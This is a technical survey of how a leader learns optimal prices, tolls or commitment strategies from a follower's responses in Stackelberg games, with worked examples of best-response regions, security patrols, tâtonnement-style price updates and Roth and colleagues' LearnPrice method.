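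Later in September, Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, matched this order. His learner compares pairs of actions at many levels of accuracy instead of keeping a single estimate of w, then picks its recommendation at random with carefully chosen probabilities. The constant in the bound is about two million, and Sakaue could not show that the method runs in polynomial time. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, solved both problems in October. They returned to the method of Cai and colleagues, in which every change to the matrix is permanent and therefore has to be small. Their learner can make larger changes because it cancels each one once its estimate has moved far enough from where it was when the change was made. Its regret stays below 13√d for every T, or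 about 41 for ten attributes.

A learner with finite regret can still go on making smaller and smaller mistakes forever. Limiting the number of mistakes takes stronger assumptions. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) proves such a limit for whole-number choices in which the best option always wins by a fixed margin. Oki and Sakaue cover problems such as choosing five items from a list. If the agent takes tea and leaves cocoa when she could have swapped them, she values tea more. In the simplest version of their method, each mistake reveals her preference between at least one new pair of items, so the learner can make at most about d² mistakes on a list of d items.

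These results assume that the agent always chooses optimally. If she does not, her choices may give the learner nothing to learn from, so Sakaue and colleagues (2025) compare the learner's predictions with the choices she actually made. Let D be the total utility she loses through poor choices. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (Sakaue, November 2026) proves a regret bound of order √d + d^¼√D, which the learner can achieve without knowing D. If D quadruples, the second term doubles.

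### Prices that somebody else sets

In most of this work the prices or the available actions come from outside, which limits what a leader can do with the results. Suppose the buyer from the running example, who values x units at √x, has faced only prices between 1/4 and 1/2. A second buyer values the first unit at only 1/2, spread evenly over it, but values further units exactly as the first buyer does. Both buy the same amount at every price in that range, so a rule that predicts one of them perfectly also predicts the other. At a price of 1, however, the first buyer takes a quarter of a unit and the second takes nothing. The seller cannot tell which buyer he has, even if he predicted every earlier purchase correctly, and he makes a profit only at prices above 1, which only the first buyer would pay.

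The online bounds hold even if an opponent chooses the feasible sets, so they cover conditions never seen before. But they limit the total loss, not when it occurs, so the next unfamiliar set may bring another loss. They also measure the loss in the agent's utility. If she is almost indifferent between two bundles, a learner who predicts the wrong one has almost no regret, even though a seller who profits from only one of them could lose the whole profit.

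To find out which buyer he has, the seller in the example must charge more than 1/2 and see whether she still buys. A merchant who sets his own prices, as in Amin and colleagues' model, can run that experiment.

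## 2009–2015: the first learners that chose their own prices and strategies

A leader who sets the prices himself can try any price he is curious about, but he must bear the cost. In the running example, a day at a price of 1/2 costs the seller half a pound. At a price of 3 he makes 1/18 of a pound a day, so he needs nine days to earn that back.

Most of the early work counted the experiments but ignored what the learner lost by running them. It also set aside the possibility that followers might mislead the leader. *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) rules out such deception by assuming that the leader meets a new follower every round, or one who cares only about the current round.

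### Best-response regions

In their model, the leader and follower each have a finite list of actions. The leader commits to a mixed strategy, which gives each of his actions a probability, and the follower sees these probabilities before she chooses. Letchford and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

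| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays U | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays D | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players chose at the same time, the leader would play U, which gives him 1 more than D whatever the follower does. Her best response to U is A, so he would get 2. If he commits to D before she chooses, she plays B and he gets 3.

The leader does better still by mixing. If he plays U with probability q, the follower expects q from A and 1 − q from B, so her best response is B when q ≤ 1/2 and A when q ≥ 1/2. Each of these intervals is a best-response region, the set of leader strategies to which one particular action is her best response. The leader's payoff rises from 3 to 3.5 across the first region, drops to 1.5 at the boundary and then climbs to 2. His best strategy is therefore q = 1/2 if she breaks the tie in his favour, or a little less if she doesn't.

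A leader who does not know the follower's payoffs can find the boundary by repeated halving. She chooses B at q = 0 and A at q = 1, so he tries the midpoint and continues with the half in which her choice changes. After twenty tries, he knows the boundary to within a millionth. If her payoffs have a limited number of digits, he can find it exactly, because a small enough interval contains only one fraction with a small enough denominator. He still doesn't know her payoffs, since she would make the same choices if they were all twice as large.

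With three leader actions, the strategies form a triangle instead of a line. The follower's expected payoff from each action is linear in the leader's probabilities, so the strategies that make her indifferent between two actions lie on a straight line. The regions are therefore polygons. Within a region the leader's payoff is also linear, so it is highest at a corner. Once he knows all the boundaries, he can find the best corner of each region by linear programming and compare them.

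The leader cannot rely on small improvements alone, because his payoff can change abruptly where two regions meet, as *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang, 2025) points out. In the small game, a leader who starts at q = 0.8 and makes small changes that increase his payoff ends at q = 1 with a payoff of 2.

### Finding the boundaries

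In the method of Letchford and colleagues, the leader tries random strategies until he has found one in every region that is not too small, where a region is the set of strategies to which the follower responds with the same action. For each action he keeps an outer estimate of its region, which at first includes every strategy. If the estimates for two actions overlap, he tries a strategy in the overlap. The follower's response differs from at least one of the two actions, say B. He already knows another strategy to which she responds with B, so her response must change somewhere on the line between the two strategies, and he finds that point by repeatedly halving the line. The point lies on a new boundary, because the known boundaries had not excluded B in the overlap. He then tries the corners of a tiny triangle around the point and repeats the halving between corners with different responses,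 which gives him enough points to draw the boundary.

Apart from a constant factor, this takes

F k log k + d k² L

queries, where d and k are the numbers of leader and follower actions and L is the number of binary digits of precision. F is 1 divided by the smallest region's share of all strategies, and it can be enormous. Suppose the follower in the small game has a third action, C, that pays her 0.501 whatever the leader does. C is her best response only when q is between 0.499 and 0.501, so the leader needs about 500 random tries on average to see it. If C pays him 10, he can't afford to miss it. With more digits in her payoffs, the region could be far narrower.

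In *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To*, Peng, Shen and colleagues (2019) replaced the random search with queries at the corners of a region's outer estimate. Every best-response region is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the follower plays A at every corner of A's outer estimate, she must play A everywhere inside it, so no undiscovered region can lie there. In the example, the corners are 0, 1/2 and 1, and one query at 1/2 reveals C.

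The number of corners grows only polynomially if either player has a fixed number of actions. If both players' numbers of actions grow, the number of corners can grow exponentially, and Peng and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this exponential growth. In one of their games, with 20 leader actions and 22 follower actions, the response most valuable to the leader may occur in a small region near one of 184,756 corners, or not at all, and only a query in that region would reveal it.

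Their method generously assumes that the learner can decide which action the follower picks at a corner, where the follower is indifferent between several. Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, avoid this assumption by querying a point slightly inside the corner. If the point is close enough, an action is best there exactly when it is best at the corner. They also found that the 2019 method could take exponentially many queries for a different reason. A random strategy with unlimited digits may fall extremely close to a boundary, and halving then takes very long to separate the two. They therefore draw their random strategies from a grid.

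### Guards and targets

Airports and coastguards already used Stackelberg games to schedule patrols, and experts estimated the attackers' payoffs. A defender would have too many possible actions to learn those payoffs by Letchford's method. For example, thirty guards who can each watch one of two targets can be assigned in more than a billion ways.

Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, observed that the attacker cares only about how likely each target is to be guarded. The defender can therefore search over one probability per target. In their example, one guard protects two targets. The attacker gains 0.5 from attacking the first target unguarded, 1 from attacking the second unguarded, and nothing from attacking a guarded target. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the guard divides his time equally, the attacker chooses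 the second target and expects to gain 1/2. The defender does best to guard the first target a third of the time and the second two thirds, which reduces the attacker's expected gain to 1/3 from either target.

To discover new regions, the defender works out his best strategy as though the attacker could choose only among targets she has attacked before, and leaves the others almost unguarded. If she attacks one of the others, he has found a new region. Blum and colleagues prove that if she doesn't, the best strategy lies in a region he already knows. Their result requires regions of some minimum size, because if the attacker would choose a harmless target only at one exact combination of probabilities, the defender could not expect to find that combination.

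For n targets, the number of queries grows roughly as n^6.5. Peng and colleagues reduced this to n³. Guarding a target less always makes it more attractive to an attacker, so they could work out in advance which corner of a region to check. For ten targets, ignoring the other factors, this reduces the number of queries from about 3 million to 1,000. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) reduced the growth to nearly linear in n.

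Even a thousand experiments could be unacceptable if each risks a successful attack. Blum and colleagues consider the approach reasonable against smugglers but questionable against terrorists. Letchford and colleagues concede that learning may sacrifice too much security and suggest that the losses might be easier to accept in online commerce. In 2012, Marecki, Tesauro and Segal tried to maximise the leader's total payoff during learning. According to Blum and colleagues, their method converges to the best strategy, but nobody had shown how quickly.

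### Tolls for a chosen traffic pattern

A road authority can choose tolls from a continuous range, so it cannot list all its options. In *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions*, Bhaskar, Ligett and colleagues (2014) assume that the authority already knows what traffic pattern it wants, perhaps one with less traffic near schools, and looks for tolls that produce it. After each change of tolls, traffic settles into an equilibrium in which no driver could lower her travel time plus toll by taking another route. The authority sees how many drivers use each road. It doesn't know how delays grow with traffic, but it knows the form of the relationship, for example that the delay on each road is a linear function a + bx of its traffic x.

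Observed traffic may not determine a and b. For example, if there is only one road, everyone takes it whatever the delay. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore search for the delays and the tolls together. They treat all the unknown numbers as the coordinates of a single point and keep track of an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains the true point. The authority charges the tolls at the ellipsoid's centre. If those tolls don't produce the desired traffic, they use the observed traffic to rule out half of the ellipsoid, including the centre, and fit a smaller ellipsoid around the remaining half.

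Suppose the authority wants traffic split equally between two roads, and measures tolls in minutes of delay. It guesses that the first road takes 10 + 20x minutes and the second 20 + 20x, where x is the share of drivers on that road. Under this guess, a toll of 10 on the first road should produce an equal split. The authority sets that toll, and 70% of drivers still take the first road. If the guess were right, the first road would now total 34 minutes, including the toll, and the second 26, so drivers would switch to the second. The authority can therefore discard this guess and every other one that gives the first road the higher total at that toll and split.

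The number of toll changes grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The tolls produce the target exactly when delays are straight-line functions, and as closely as the authority wishes when delays are convex polynomials of known maximum degree. Bhaskar and colleagues also prove that in some networks the number of changes must grow at least in proportion to the number of roads.

The authority cannot use traffic counts alone to find the traffic pattern with the shortest average journey. Barman, Bhaskar and Swamy (2015) prove this in *Computing Optimal Tolls in Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions* with two networks that produce the same traffic under all tolls but have different best patterns. Suppose a road's travel time depends on x, the fraction of drivers who use it. In one city both roads take 20x minutes, while in another the first road takes 30x and the second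 10 + 10x. At any split, the difference in travel time between the two roads is the same in both cities, so drivers react identically to every toll. Without tolls they split equally. This is the best pattern in the first city, but in the second the average journey is shortest with three eighths of drivers on the first road.

Barman and colleagues show that an authority that also sees total travel time can minimise it with polynomially many toll changes. The authority can use the earlier method to produce any achievable traffic pattern, observe the total, and search for the pattern with the lowest one. Roth and colleagues independently found a similar result for delays of unknown form.

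### A buyer with linear utility

In Amin and colleagues' model, any profit the seller loses while experimenting with prices counts against him. The buyer has a fixed budget and linear utility, at most one unit of each good is available, and no price may exceed 1 pound. She always spends her whole budget, so the seller's revenue is fixed, and he can raise his profit only by steering her towards goods that cost him little to supply.

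Suppose she has 1 pound a day and values a unit of coffee at 1, tea at 0.8 and cocoa at 0.4. The seller needs to learn only the ratios between these values. In the first stage he charges 1 pound a unit for all three, and she buys only coffee. He then lowers the price of tea until she switches some of her spending to it. This happens just below 0.8, where tea begins to offer more value per pound than coffee, so he learns that a unit of tea is worth 0.8 times as much to her as a unit of coffee. He learns the ratio for cocoa in the same way.

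If she buys several goods at the top price, the seller lowers the prices of the other goods together, keeping those goods equally attractive to her, until she stops buying one of her favourites. The prices at that point reveal that favourite's relative value. If she never stops buying a favourite, he charges 1 pound for it.

In the second stage he calculates one candidate price list for each good. For coffee, he sets every price equal to the good's value relative to coffee, with a cap of 1 pound, which gives 1, 0.8 and 0.4. He calculates the other two lists the same way, using values relative to tea and to cocoa. Amin and colleagues prove that one of these lists allows the highest possible profit if the buyer breaks ties in the seller's favour. Suppose a unit of coffee costs him 0.9 pounds, a unit of tea 0.5 and a unit of cocoa 0.1. At the coffee list's prices, she is indifferent between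 all three goods. He would like her to buy a whole unit of cocoa and three quarters of a unit of tea, for a profit of about 53 pence. He can get nearly that much by slightly lowering the prices of cocoa and tea. With either of the other two lists, she spends the whole pound on coffee and he makes a profit of 10 pence.

The number of price changes in the first stage is roughly proportional to the number of goods. Amin and colleagues count the seller's maximum possible loss for each day of that stage. Even so, the total loss from learning does not grow with the number of trading days, T, so the average daily loss falls in proportion to 1/T.

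Both stages require each good to have a single fixed value. The seller must also assume that the values are multiples of some known step, so that he can learn them exactly. A buyer who values x units at √x buys some at every price, so she has no switching price, and the seller would have to learn a curve instead of a number. If the goods also affect each other's value, as milk affects the value of coffee, he cannot learn a separate curve for each good. The second stage fails too, because he needs fixed values to draw up the short list of candidate prices.

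In early 2015, a grocer with ten goods and a customer of this kind had no suitable method for setting prices. With 100 possible prices for each good, he would have 10²⁰ price lists, far too many for the method of Letchford and colleagues, which treats each one as a separate action. Unlike Bhaskar's road authority, he had no target bundle. He knew little more about his customer's utility than that it was concave, and he needed a way to find profitable prices for all ten goods at once.

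## 2015–2016: optimising profit without learning the utility function

Roth and colleagues circulated a method for this grocer in November 2015 and presented it at the Symposium on Theory of Computing in June 2016. The seller never estimates the buyer's utility function, unlike in the earlier method that Aaron Roth developed with Amin and others. He searches over the bundles he might sell, and for each one he finds prices at which she chooses to buy it.

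### Why price is the wrong variable

In the running example, the buyer values x units at √x and buys 1/(4p²) units at price p. The seller takes in p times that quantity and pays 1 for each unit, so

profit = 1/(4p) − 1/(4p²).

This profit is not a concave function of price. It rises to a peak, then falls towards zero, and is convex beyond p = 3. For example, prices of 4 and 12 earn profits of 0.047 and 0.019, which average 0.033. If the function were concave, a price of 8, halfway between them, would earn at least that average, but it earns only 0.027.

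This causes little trouble with one good, because profit rises until the best price and falls after it, so the seller can compare two nearby prices to tell whether to raise or lower the price. With ten goods, the seller needs a general search method, and the standard efficient ones have guarantees only for concave functions.

Roth and colleagues solved this by describing profit in terms of what the buyer purchases. To sell x units, the seller must charge 1/(2√x). His revenue is then x/(2√x), which is √x/2, and

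profit = √x/2 − x.

This function is concave, and its slope, 1/(4√x) − 1, is zero at x = 1/16, so the seller makes the most profit from this buyer by selling a sixteenth of a unit. The price that sells this amount is 2. The seller takes in 1/8, pays 1/16, and keeps 1/16.

The possible sales are the same as before, but the halfway points have moved. Prices of 4 and 12 sell 1/64 and 1/576 of a unit. The quantity halfway between these sells at a price of about 5.4, rather than the halfway price of 8, and earns 0.038, which is above the average of 0.033 for the two original prices.

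The same change of variable works in other pricing problems. In *Query-Sample Tradeoffs for Revenue Maximization* (2026), a seller offers a single item to randomly drawn buyers, who accept or refuse. If the buyers' values follow a regular distribution, revenue is concave in the probability of a sale. The seller can therefore compare revenue at two points, discard the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeat. After seeing one buyer's value, the seller needs on the order of 1/ε³ offers to reach accuracy ε.

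### What the method assumes

Let d be the number of goods. Roth and colleagues make these assumptions:

- **The bundles.** The buyer chooses from a bounded convex set of bundles that the seller knows. She can buy any positive amount of each good up to at least one unit, and if she can buy a bundle, she can also buy some scaled-down version of it. The set must also not be too elongated: it contains a ball and fits inside another whose radius is at most about √d times as large.
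- **The cost.** The seller's cost c(x) is convex, and a small change in the bundle changes it by at most a fixed multiple of the size of the change. The seller does not have to know the function, because he sees his profit after every sale.
- **The valuation.** The buyer's value v(x) never falls when she gets more of a good. It is differentiable and strongly concave, and for some constants λ and β, with β at most 1, the values of two bundles x and y differ by at most λ‖x − y‖^β, where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them.

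The last condition allows v to be infinitely steep at zero. For example, √x satisfies it with λ = 1 and β = 1/2. The seller must know λ, β and the strong-concavity constant σ in advance, or have safe bounds on them, because he uses them to decide how far to move his prices and how many purchases to observe.

Roth and colleagues also assume that v is homogeneous. They use this only for some steps of the argument.

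### The best prices for a given bundle

By the price rule, the most profitable way to sell a bundle x is to set each good's price equal to its marginal value at x. In symbols, p = ∇v(x), where the gradient ∇v(x) is the list of marginal values.

At these prices, her utility v − p·x has zero slope in every direction at the bundle x. Since her utility is concave, x maximises it, so she buys x.

Now suppose that another price list q also leads her to buy x. She could have bought slightly less of everything, so she cannot gain by doing so. If she cut every quantity by a small fraction ε, she would lose about ε∇v(x)·x in value and save εq·x in payments. Since she cannot gain from the cut, q·x is at most ∇v(x)·x, so q brings in no more money than ∇v(x) does.

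If x is an interior bundle, price must equal marginal value for every good, so ∇v(x) is the only price list that sells it.

At the boundary, many prices may lead to the same purchase. If the buyer in the example can take at most one unit, she buys the whole unit at 0.5 and at any lower price, but the seller loses 0.5 at a price of 0.5 and 0.7 at a price of 0.3.

### How homogeneity makes profit concave

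With the best prices for each bundle, profit becomes a function of the bundle alone:

r(x) = ∇v(x)·x − c(x).

This function need not be concave, even when v is. Ji, Mehta and Telgarsky (2017), in *Social welfare and profit maximization from revealed preferences*, give an example with one good and no costs. The marginal value decreases with quantity, from 2 at one unit to 1 at two units, so the seller takes in 2 by selling either one unit at a price of 2 or two units at a price of 1. If the marginal value is 1.2 at one and a half units, selling that quantity brings in only 1.8, and revenue has two separate peaks.

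Homogeneity rules this out. The function v is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying every quantity by s multiplies the value by s^k:

v(sx) = s^k v(x).

The function √x has degree 1/2, because four times as much is worth twice as much. To see what this implies for revenue, differentiate both sides with respect to s. The left side gives ∇v(sx)·x and the right side gives k s^(k−1) v(x). At s = 1 this becomes

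∇v(x)·x = k v(x),

which is Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions. The left side is the seller's revenue, so

r(x) = k v(x) − c(x).

Since v is concave and c is convex, r is concave.

The seller thus collects a fixed share k of the buyer's value, whatever bundle she buys. A homogeneous v with positive degree is zero at the empty bundle, so concavity makes half a bundle worth at least half as much as the whole. Homogeneity makes it worth (1/2)^k as much, so k cannot exceed 1. In the example, k is 1/2, so the buyer pays 1/8 for the sixteenth of a unit, which is worth 1/4 to her.

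Two families of valuations that economists often use are homogeneous. A Cobb-Douglas valuation multiplies powers of the quantities together:

v(x) = x₁^a₁ × x₂^a₂ × … × x_d^a_d.

Its degree is the sum of the exponents, which must be below 1 here. A valuation with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, adds the powers first:

v(x) = (a₁x₁^ρ + … + a_d x_d^ρ)^b,

where ρ and ρb are both below 1, and the degree is ρb. Both families can describe goods that affect each other's value. For example, a buyer who values c units of coffee and m units of milk at (cm)^¼ has no use for either without the other.

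Roth and colleagues use homogeneity to show that profit is concave in the bundle and that similar bundles bring similar profits. Neither the price rule above nor their procedure for finding the prices that sell a chosen bundle depends on it. Homogeneity is sufficient for concavity but not necessary. For example, ln(1 + x) is not homogeneous, but a buyer with that valuation brings in revenue of x/(1 + x), which is concave.

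A seller who can't assume that valuations are homogeneous or strongly concave may need many more experiments. Ji and colleagues consider valuations that are concave and treat each good separately. They prove that, even with no production costs, getting within ε of the best revenue can require a number of price lists proportional to d/ε.

Homogeneity is a stronger assumption than it may look, because it can make much of the search unnecessary. If the most profitable bundle is interior, the slope of k v(x) − c(x) is zero there, so k∇v(x) equals the marginal costs. The prices are ∇v(x), so each good's best price is its marginal cost divided by k. In the example, that price is 1/(1/2) = 2.

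The seller can find k by multiplying all his prices by the same number and seeing how much the size of the buyer's bundle changes. The proportions of the bundle stay the same. In the example, doubling the price from 1 to 2 reduces the purchase from 1/4 to 1/16 of a unit. Multiplying the quantity by 1/4 therefore multiplies the marginal value by 2, so (1/4)^(k−1) = 2 and k = 1/2. If the seller knows what each good costs him, and that cost is the same for every unit, he can work out his best prices after two purchases. He needs a search when he doesn't know his costs, or when the cost of another unit depends on how much he makes. The method of Roth and colleagues covers both cases and does not use k.

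### LearnPrice: finding prices that sell a target bundle

To use the concave function r(x), the seller has to get the buyer to choose the bundles he wants to test, but he does not know the prices, ∇v(x), that would sell them.

Roth and colleagues call their solution LearnPrice. Write t for the target bundle and tⱼ for the quantity of good j in it. They begin with a problem that has an obvious answer:

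maximise v(x), with xⱼ ≤ tⱼ for every good j.

More of a good never reduces the buyer's value, so the best choice is t itself. Now replace the limits with prices. The buyer may exceed the limit on good j, but she pays pⱼ for each unit above it and receives pⱼ for each unit below it. Her objective becomes

L(x, p) = v(x) − p·(x − t),

which is the Lagrangian of the problem. It equals her ordinary utility, v(x) − p·x, plus the amount p·t. She cannot affect p·t, so she chooses the same bundle as she would in the shop.

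Let g(p) be the highest value of L that she can reach at prices p. This dual function equals U(p) + p·t, where U(p) is the highest utility she can get in the shop. She can always choose t, which gives L = v(t), so g(p) is never below v(t). It equals v(t) exactly when t is a best choice for her. The seller can therefore find the right prices by minimising g.

He cannot calculate g, because he does not know v. But he can observe a subgradient of it. If she buys x at prices p, then −x is a subgradient of U at p. The other term, p·t, has slope t. So

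t − x is a subgradient of g at p.

The seller knows both the target and the purchase. Since g is convex, he can minimise it by stepping against this subgradient:

new pⱼ = pⱼ + η(xⱼ − tⱼ),

where η is the step size. He raises the price of every good she buys too much of and lowers the price of every good she buys too little of. If the new prices are negative or too large, he moves them to the nearest permitted ones.

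This rule resembles tâtonnement, or groping, a process in which prices rise for goods in excess demand and fall for goods in excess supply. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2021) recounts that Léon Walras described it in the 1870s. Researchers later recognised it as subgradient descent in one standard type of market. Walras's process adjusts prices to match demand to the market's supply, whereas LearnPrice matches demand to whatever bundle the seller wants to test.

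With a fixed step size, prices may not settle exactly. *On the Convergence of Tâtonnement for Linear Fisher Markets* (2024) shows that when buyers have fixed budgets and linear utilities, prices quickly approach a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and that this neighbourhood shrinks with the step size. Roth and colleagues also use a fixed step size, but at the end their seller takes the average of all the prices he has tried.

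### Five steps of the example

Suppose the seller wants to sell 1/16 (0.0625) of a unit and does not know that the right price is 2. He starts at a price of 1 with a step size of 8. The last column shows g, which is 1/(4p) + p/16 in this example. Its minimum is 0.25, which is the buyer's value for the target amount.

| Price | Purchase | Purchase minus target | Next price | g (hidden from the seller) |
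|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.2500 | +0.1875 | 2.50 | 0.3125 |
| 2.50 | 0.0400 | −0.0225 | 2.32 | 0.2563 |
| 2.32 | 0.0464 | −0.0161 | 2.19 | 0.2528 |
| 2.19 | 0.0521 | −0.0104 | 2.11 | 0.2510 |
| 2.11 | 0.0563 | −0.0062 | 2.06 | 0.2503 |

At a price of 1 the buyer takes four times as much as the seller wants to sell, so he raises the price by 8 × 0.1875, or 1.50. She now buys too little, so he lowers the price by smaller and smaller amounts as her purchases approach the target. At the next price, 2.06, she buys 0.0590.

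He did not need LearnPrice for this example, because with one good he could try various prices and plot his profit against the quantity sold. With ten goods, a change in the price of milk may change how much coffee the buyer wants, so he cannot directly tell which ten prices would sell a given bundle. The same update still works, because he only needs to compare the amount of each good bought with its target.

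### From nearly right prices to nearly the right bundle

Subgradient descent brings g close to its minimum, but the seller wants the purchase to be close to the target. Nearly right prices would not ensure this if a small change in prices could cause a large change in the purchase.

Strong concavity excludes this. Suppose she buys x at prices p. The gap between g(p) and v(t) is then exactly the utility she would lose if she had to take t at those prices instead of x. Under strong concavity, every bundle other than her favourite is worse by at least σ/2 times the squared distance from it. Therefore

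σ/2 × ‖x − t‖² ≤ g(p) − v(t).

If the seller gets the gap down to σε²/2, her purchase is within ε of the target.

In the last row of the table, the gap is about 0.00035. If she can buy at most one unit, σ is 1/4, and the inequality guarantees that her purchase is within 0.053 of the target. The actual distance is 0.006. The guarantee is loose because σ has to hold over the whole range, and √x curves much more sharply around 1/16 than near one unit.

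LearnPrice also needs an upper limit on prices, because the guarantee for subgradient descent depends on how far the right prices might be from the starting point. For √x, the price must be 50 to sell a ten-thousandth of a unit, and higher still to sell less. Roth and colleagues set the limit high enough that it raises the minimum of g by at most σε²/4, and they account for this increase when they set the accuracy of the search.

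### Searching for the best bundle

The seller can now test any bundle by running LearnPrice and looking at his profit, but he still has to decide which bundles to test. His measurements are slightly wrong because the buyer purchases a bundle that is only close to the target. This rules out some obvious approaches, such as estimating the slope of profit from two nearby bundles. If the bundles were 0.01 apart, an error of 0.001 in one of the profits would change the slope by 0.1.

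Roth and colleagues use a search method from *Escaping the Local Minima via Simulated Annealing* (Belloni, Liang and colleagues, 2015). The method needs only the approximate value of a concave function at each point, and it tolerates errors of up to 1/d of its target accuracy.

The search draws bundles at random and gradually favours the profitable ones. A bundle with profit r has a weight of e^(r/T), where T is called the temperature. In the example, the best bundle earns 4/64 and the bundle that sells at a price of 4 earns 3/64. At a temperature of 1, the best bundle has 1.02 times the weight of the other. At 0.01 it has about 5 times the weight, and at 0.001 about 6 million times. The search starts at a high temperature and multiplies it by 1 − 1/√d at each stage.

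To draw a bundle, the search starts from an earlier one, picks a random line through it, and moves to a random point on that line, chosen according to the weights. It repeats this many times. The moves can be long, so the search does not get stuck on false peaks that measurement errors create.

Belloni and colleagues count about d³ moves for each draw. The search keeps about d bundles going at once and uses them to estimate how the likely bundles are spread out, so that it can scale the random directions to match. Cooling takes about √d stages. Multiplying these gives about d^4.5 profit measurements, ignoring logarithmic factors. For ten goods that is roughly 32,000 target bundles, each with its own run of LearnPrice.

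The seller has to keep this search away from the boundary of the feasible set, where LearnPrice might return prices that sell the right bundle too cheaply, as with the buyer who takes a whole unit at 0.3 as well as at 0.5. He would then underestimate what the bundle could earn. Roth and colleagues therefore shrink the set slightly, search inside it, and set the error of LearnPrice small enough that the actual purchases are interior too. The buyer chooses an interior bundle only at the most profitable prices for it, so the profit the seller observes is the true value of r at the bundle she bought. The excluded strip may contain the best bundle, but similar bundles bring similar profits, so the seller loses little by leaving it out.

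### The guarantee and its price

Together, these steps give the profit theorem. For any α above zero, the seller finds prices whose expected profit, over the random draws of the search, is within α of the highest possible. With the other constants fixed, the number of purchases he must observe is at most polynomial in d and 1/α.

The polynomial can be enormous. To get within ε of one target, LearnPrice uses

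32 d L² γ² / (ε⁴σ²)

purchases, where γ is the length of the largest bundle and L is the price limit divided by √d. For the buyer who values x units at √x and can buy at most one, an accuracy of 0.01 requires L = 160,000 and about 10²¹ purchases. The fifth price in the table was already accurate enough. The formula has to cover every target, including tiny ones that sell only at very high prices, and it uses a step size small enough for the worst case.

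Roth and colleagues give a much faster variant for buyers who always choose their best bundle exactly. It minimises the same function g with the ellipsoid method that Bhaskar's road authority used. The variant searches only over prices, whereas the authority had to include the unknown delay functions in its search and so needed to know their form.

With one good, the method repeatedly halves the range of possible prices. If the seller knows that the price at which the buyer will choose 1/16 of a unit is between 1 and 4, the seller can find it to within 0.003 in ten tries.

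For d goods, the variant needs on the order of d² log(1/ε) purchases per target. With the constants that Roth and colleagues use, an accuracy of 0.01 in the example takes about 600 purchases instead of 10²¹, and an accuracy of 0.001 takes about 230 more. But the variant discards each half permanently, so a single mistaken purchase can eliminate the right prices. Subgradient descent is slower but can recover from such errors.

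With the ellipsoid variant, the whole method needs about d^6.5 purchases, multiplied by logarithmic factors. For the grocer with ten goods, this is more than 3 million. That is far fewer than his 10²⁰ possible price lists, but a customer who shopped once a day would take over 8,000 years to make that many purchases, and her tastes would have to stay the same throughout. The theorem shows that the number of purchases needed grows polynomially with the number of goods, but it doesn't give a small shop a practical way to set prices.

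Most of that total comes from the search over bundles, and faster searches now exist. *Efficient Convex Optimization with Membership Oracles* (2017) gives a method that minimises a convex function with about d² evaluations. If a seller could measure profits accurately enough to use it with the ellipsoid variant, the total would be around d⁴, or 10,000 purchases for ten goods, ignoring logarithmic factors.

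A search that uses only profit values probably cannot do much better. According to *A Nearly Quadratic Lower Bound for Linear Optimization over Convex Bodies* (2026), Kerger presented an AI proof that any deterministic method needs nearly d² exact function values in the worst case. But this lower bound does not apply to a search that uses slopes. The prices that sell a bundle are the slopes of v there, so a seller who knows k and his marginal costs can calculate the slope of his profit at every bundle he tests.

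The theorem also does not account for the seller's losses while he searches. As published, every run of LearnPrice starts with all prices at zero, so the buyer takes as much as she can for free. In the example, he loses a whole unit each run. The guarantee also assumes that she always buys whatever maximises her utility that day. A buyer who pretended to have a different utility could lead him to the best prices for that utility instead.

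Ji and colleagues later replaced the two nested searches with a single, simpler one over prices, but for maximising welfare and not profit.

### What the seller still does not know

When the search ends, the seller has a nearly optimal price list and knows what the buyer purchases at those prices. He can infer the approximate slope of v at that bundle from the prices, and he has similar information about every other bundle he tested.

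If the seller trusts the assumption of homogeneity, he can also learn what the bundle is worth to the buyer. His revenue is k v(x), so once he has worked out k from two purchases, he can divide revenue by k to get v(x). In the example, 1/8 divided by 1/2 gives 1/4, which is √(1/16). He then also knows the value of every larger or smaller bundle with the same proportions, and with a single good this is the whole utility function. Homogeneity also lets him distinguish v from v + 10, because adding a constant to a homogeneous function makes it no longer homogeneous. The method does not require him to learn the utility function, however.

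With several goods, the seller may not know how the buyer's value depends on their proportions. For example, one buyer might value c units of coffee and m units of milk at (cm)^¼, and another might value them at (√c + √m)/2. Both functions have degree 1/2, and the two buyers purchase the same bundle whenever coffee and milk have the same price. If each drink costs the seller 1 per unit, his best price for each is 2, and either buyer takes 1/64 of a unit of each.

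Now suppose that the cost of milk doubles. The best price of milk rises to 4 and the best price of coffee stays at 2, whichever buyer the seller has. The buyer who has no use for coffee without milk buys 29% less coffee, while the other buys as much as before. A seller who has only charged equal prices can set the new prices correctly, but he cannot tell how much coffee to stock.

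## 2015–2016: the general theorem, with tolls, contracts and noise

LearnPrice works for any follower who responds to the leader's action as a buyer responds to prices. Roth and colleagues therefore defined a wider class of Stackelberg games, proved a theorem for the whole class, and applied it to road tolls and payment contracts.

### The general theorem

Write p for the leader's action and x for the follower's, each a list of d numbers. The follower's utility must have the form

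φ(x) − p·x,

where φ is a strongly concave function that the leader does not know. In the shop, φ is the buyer's value v. Because p enters only through p·x, the leader can steer the follower to a target action with the same update that the seller used for prices.

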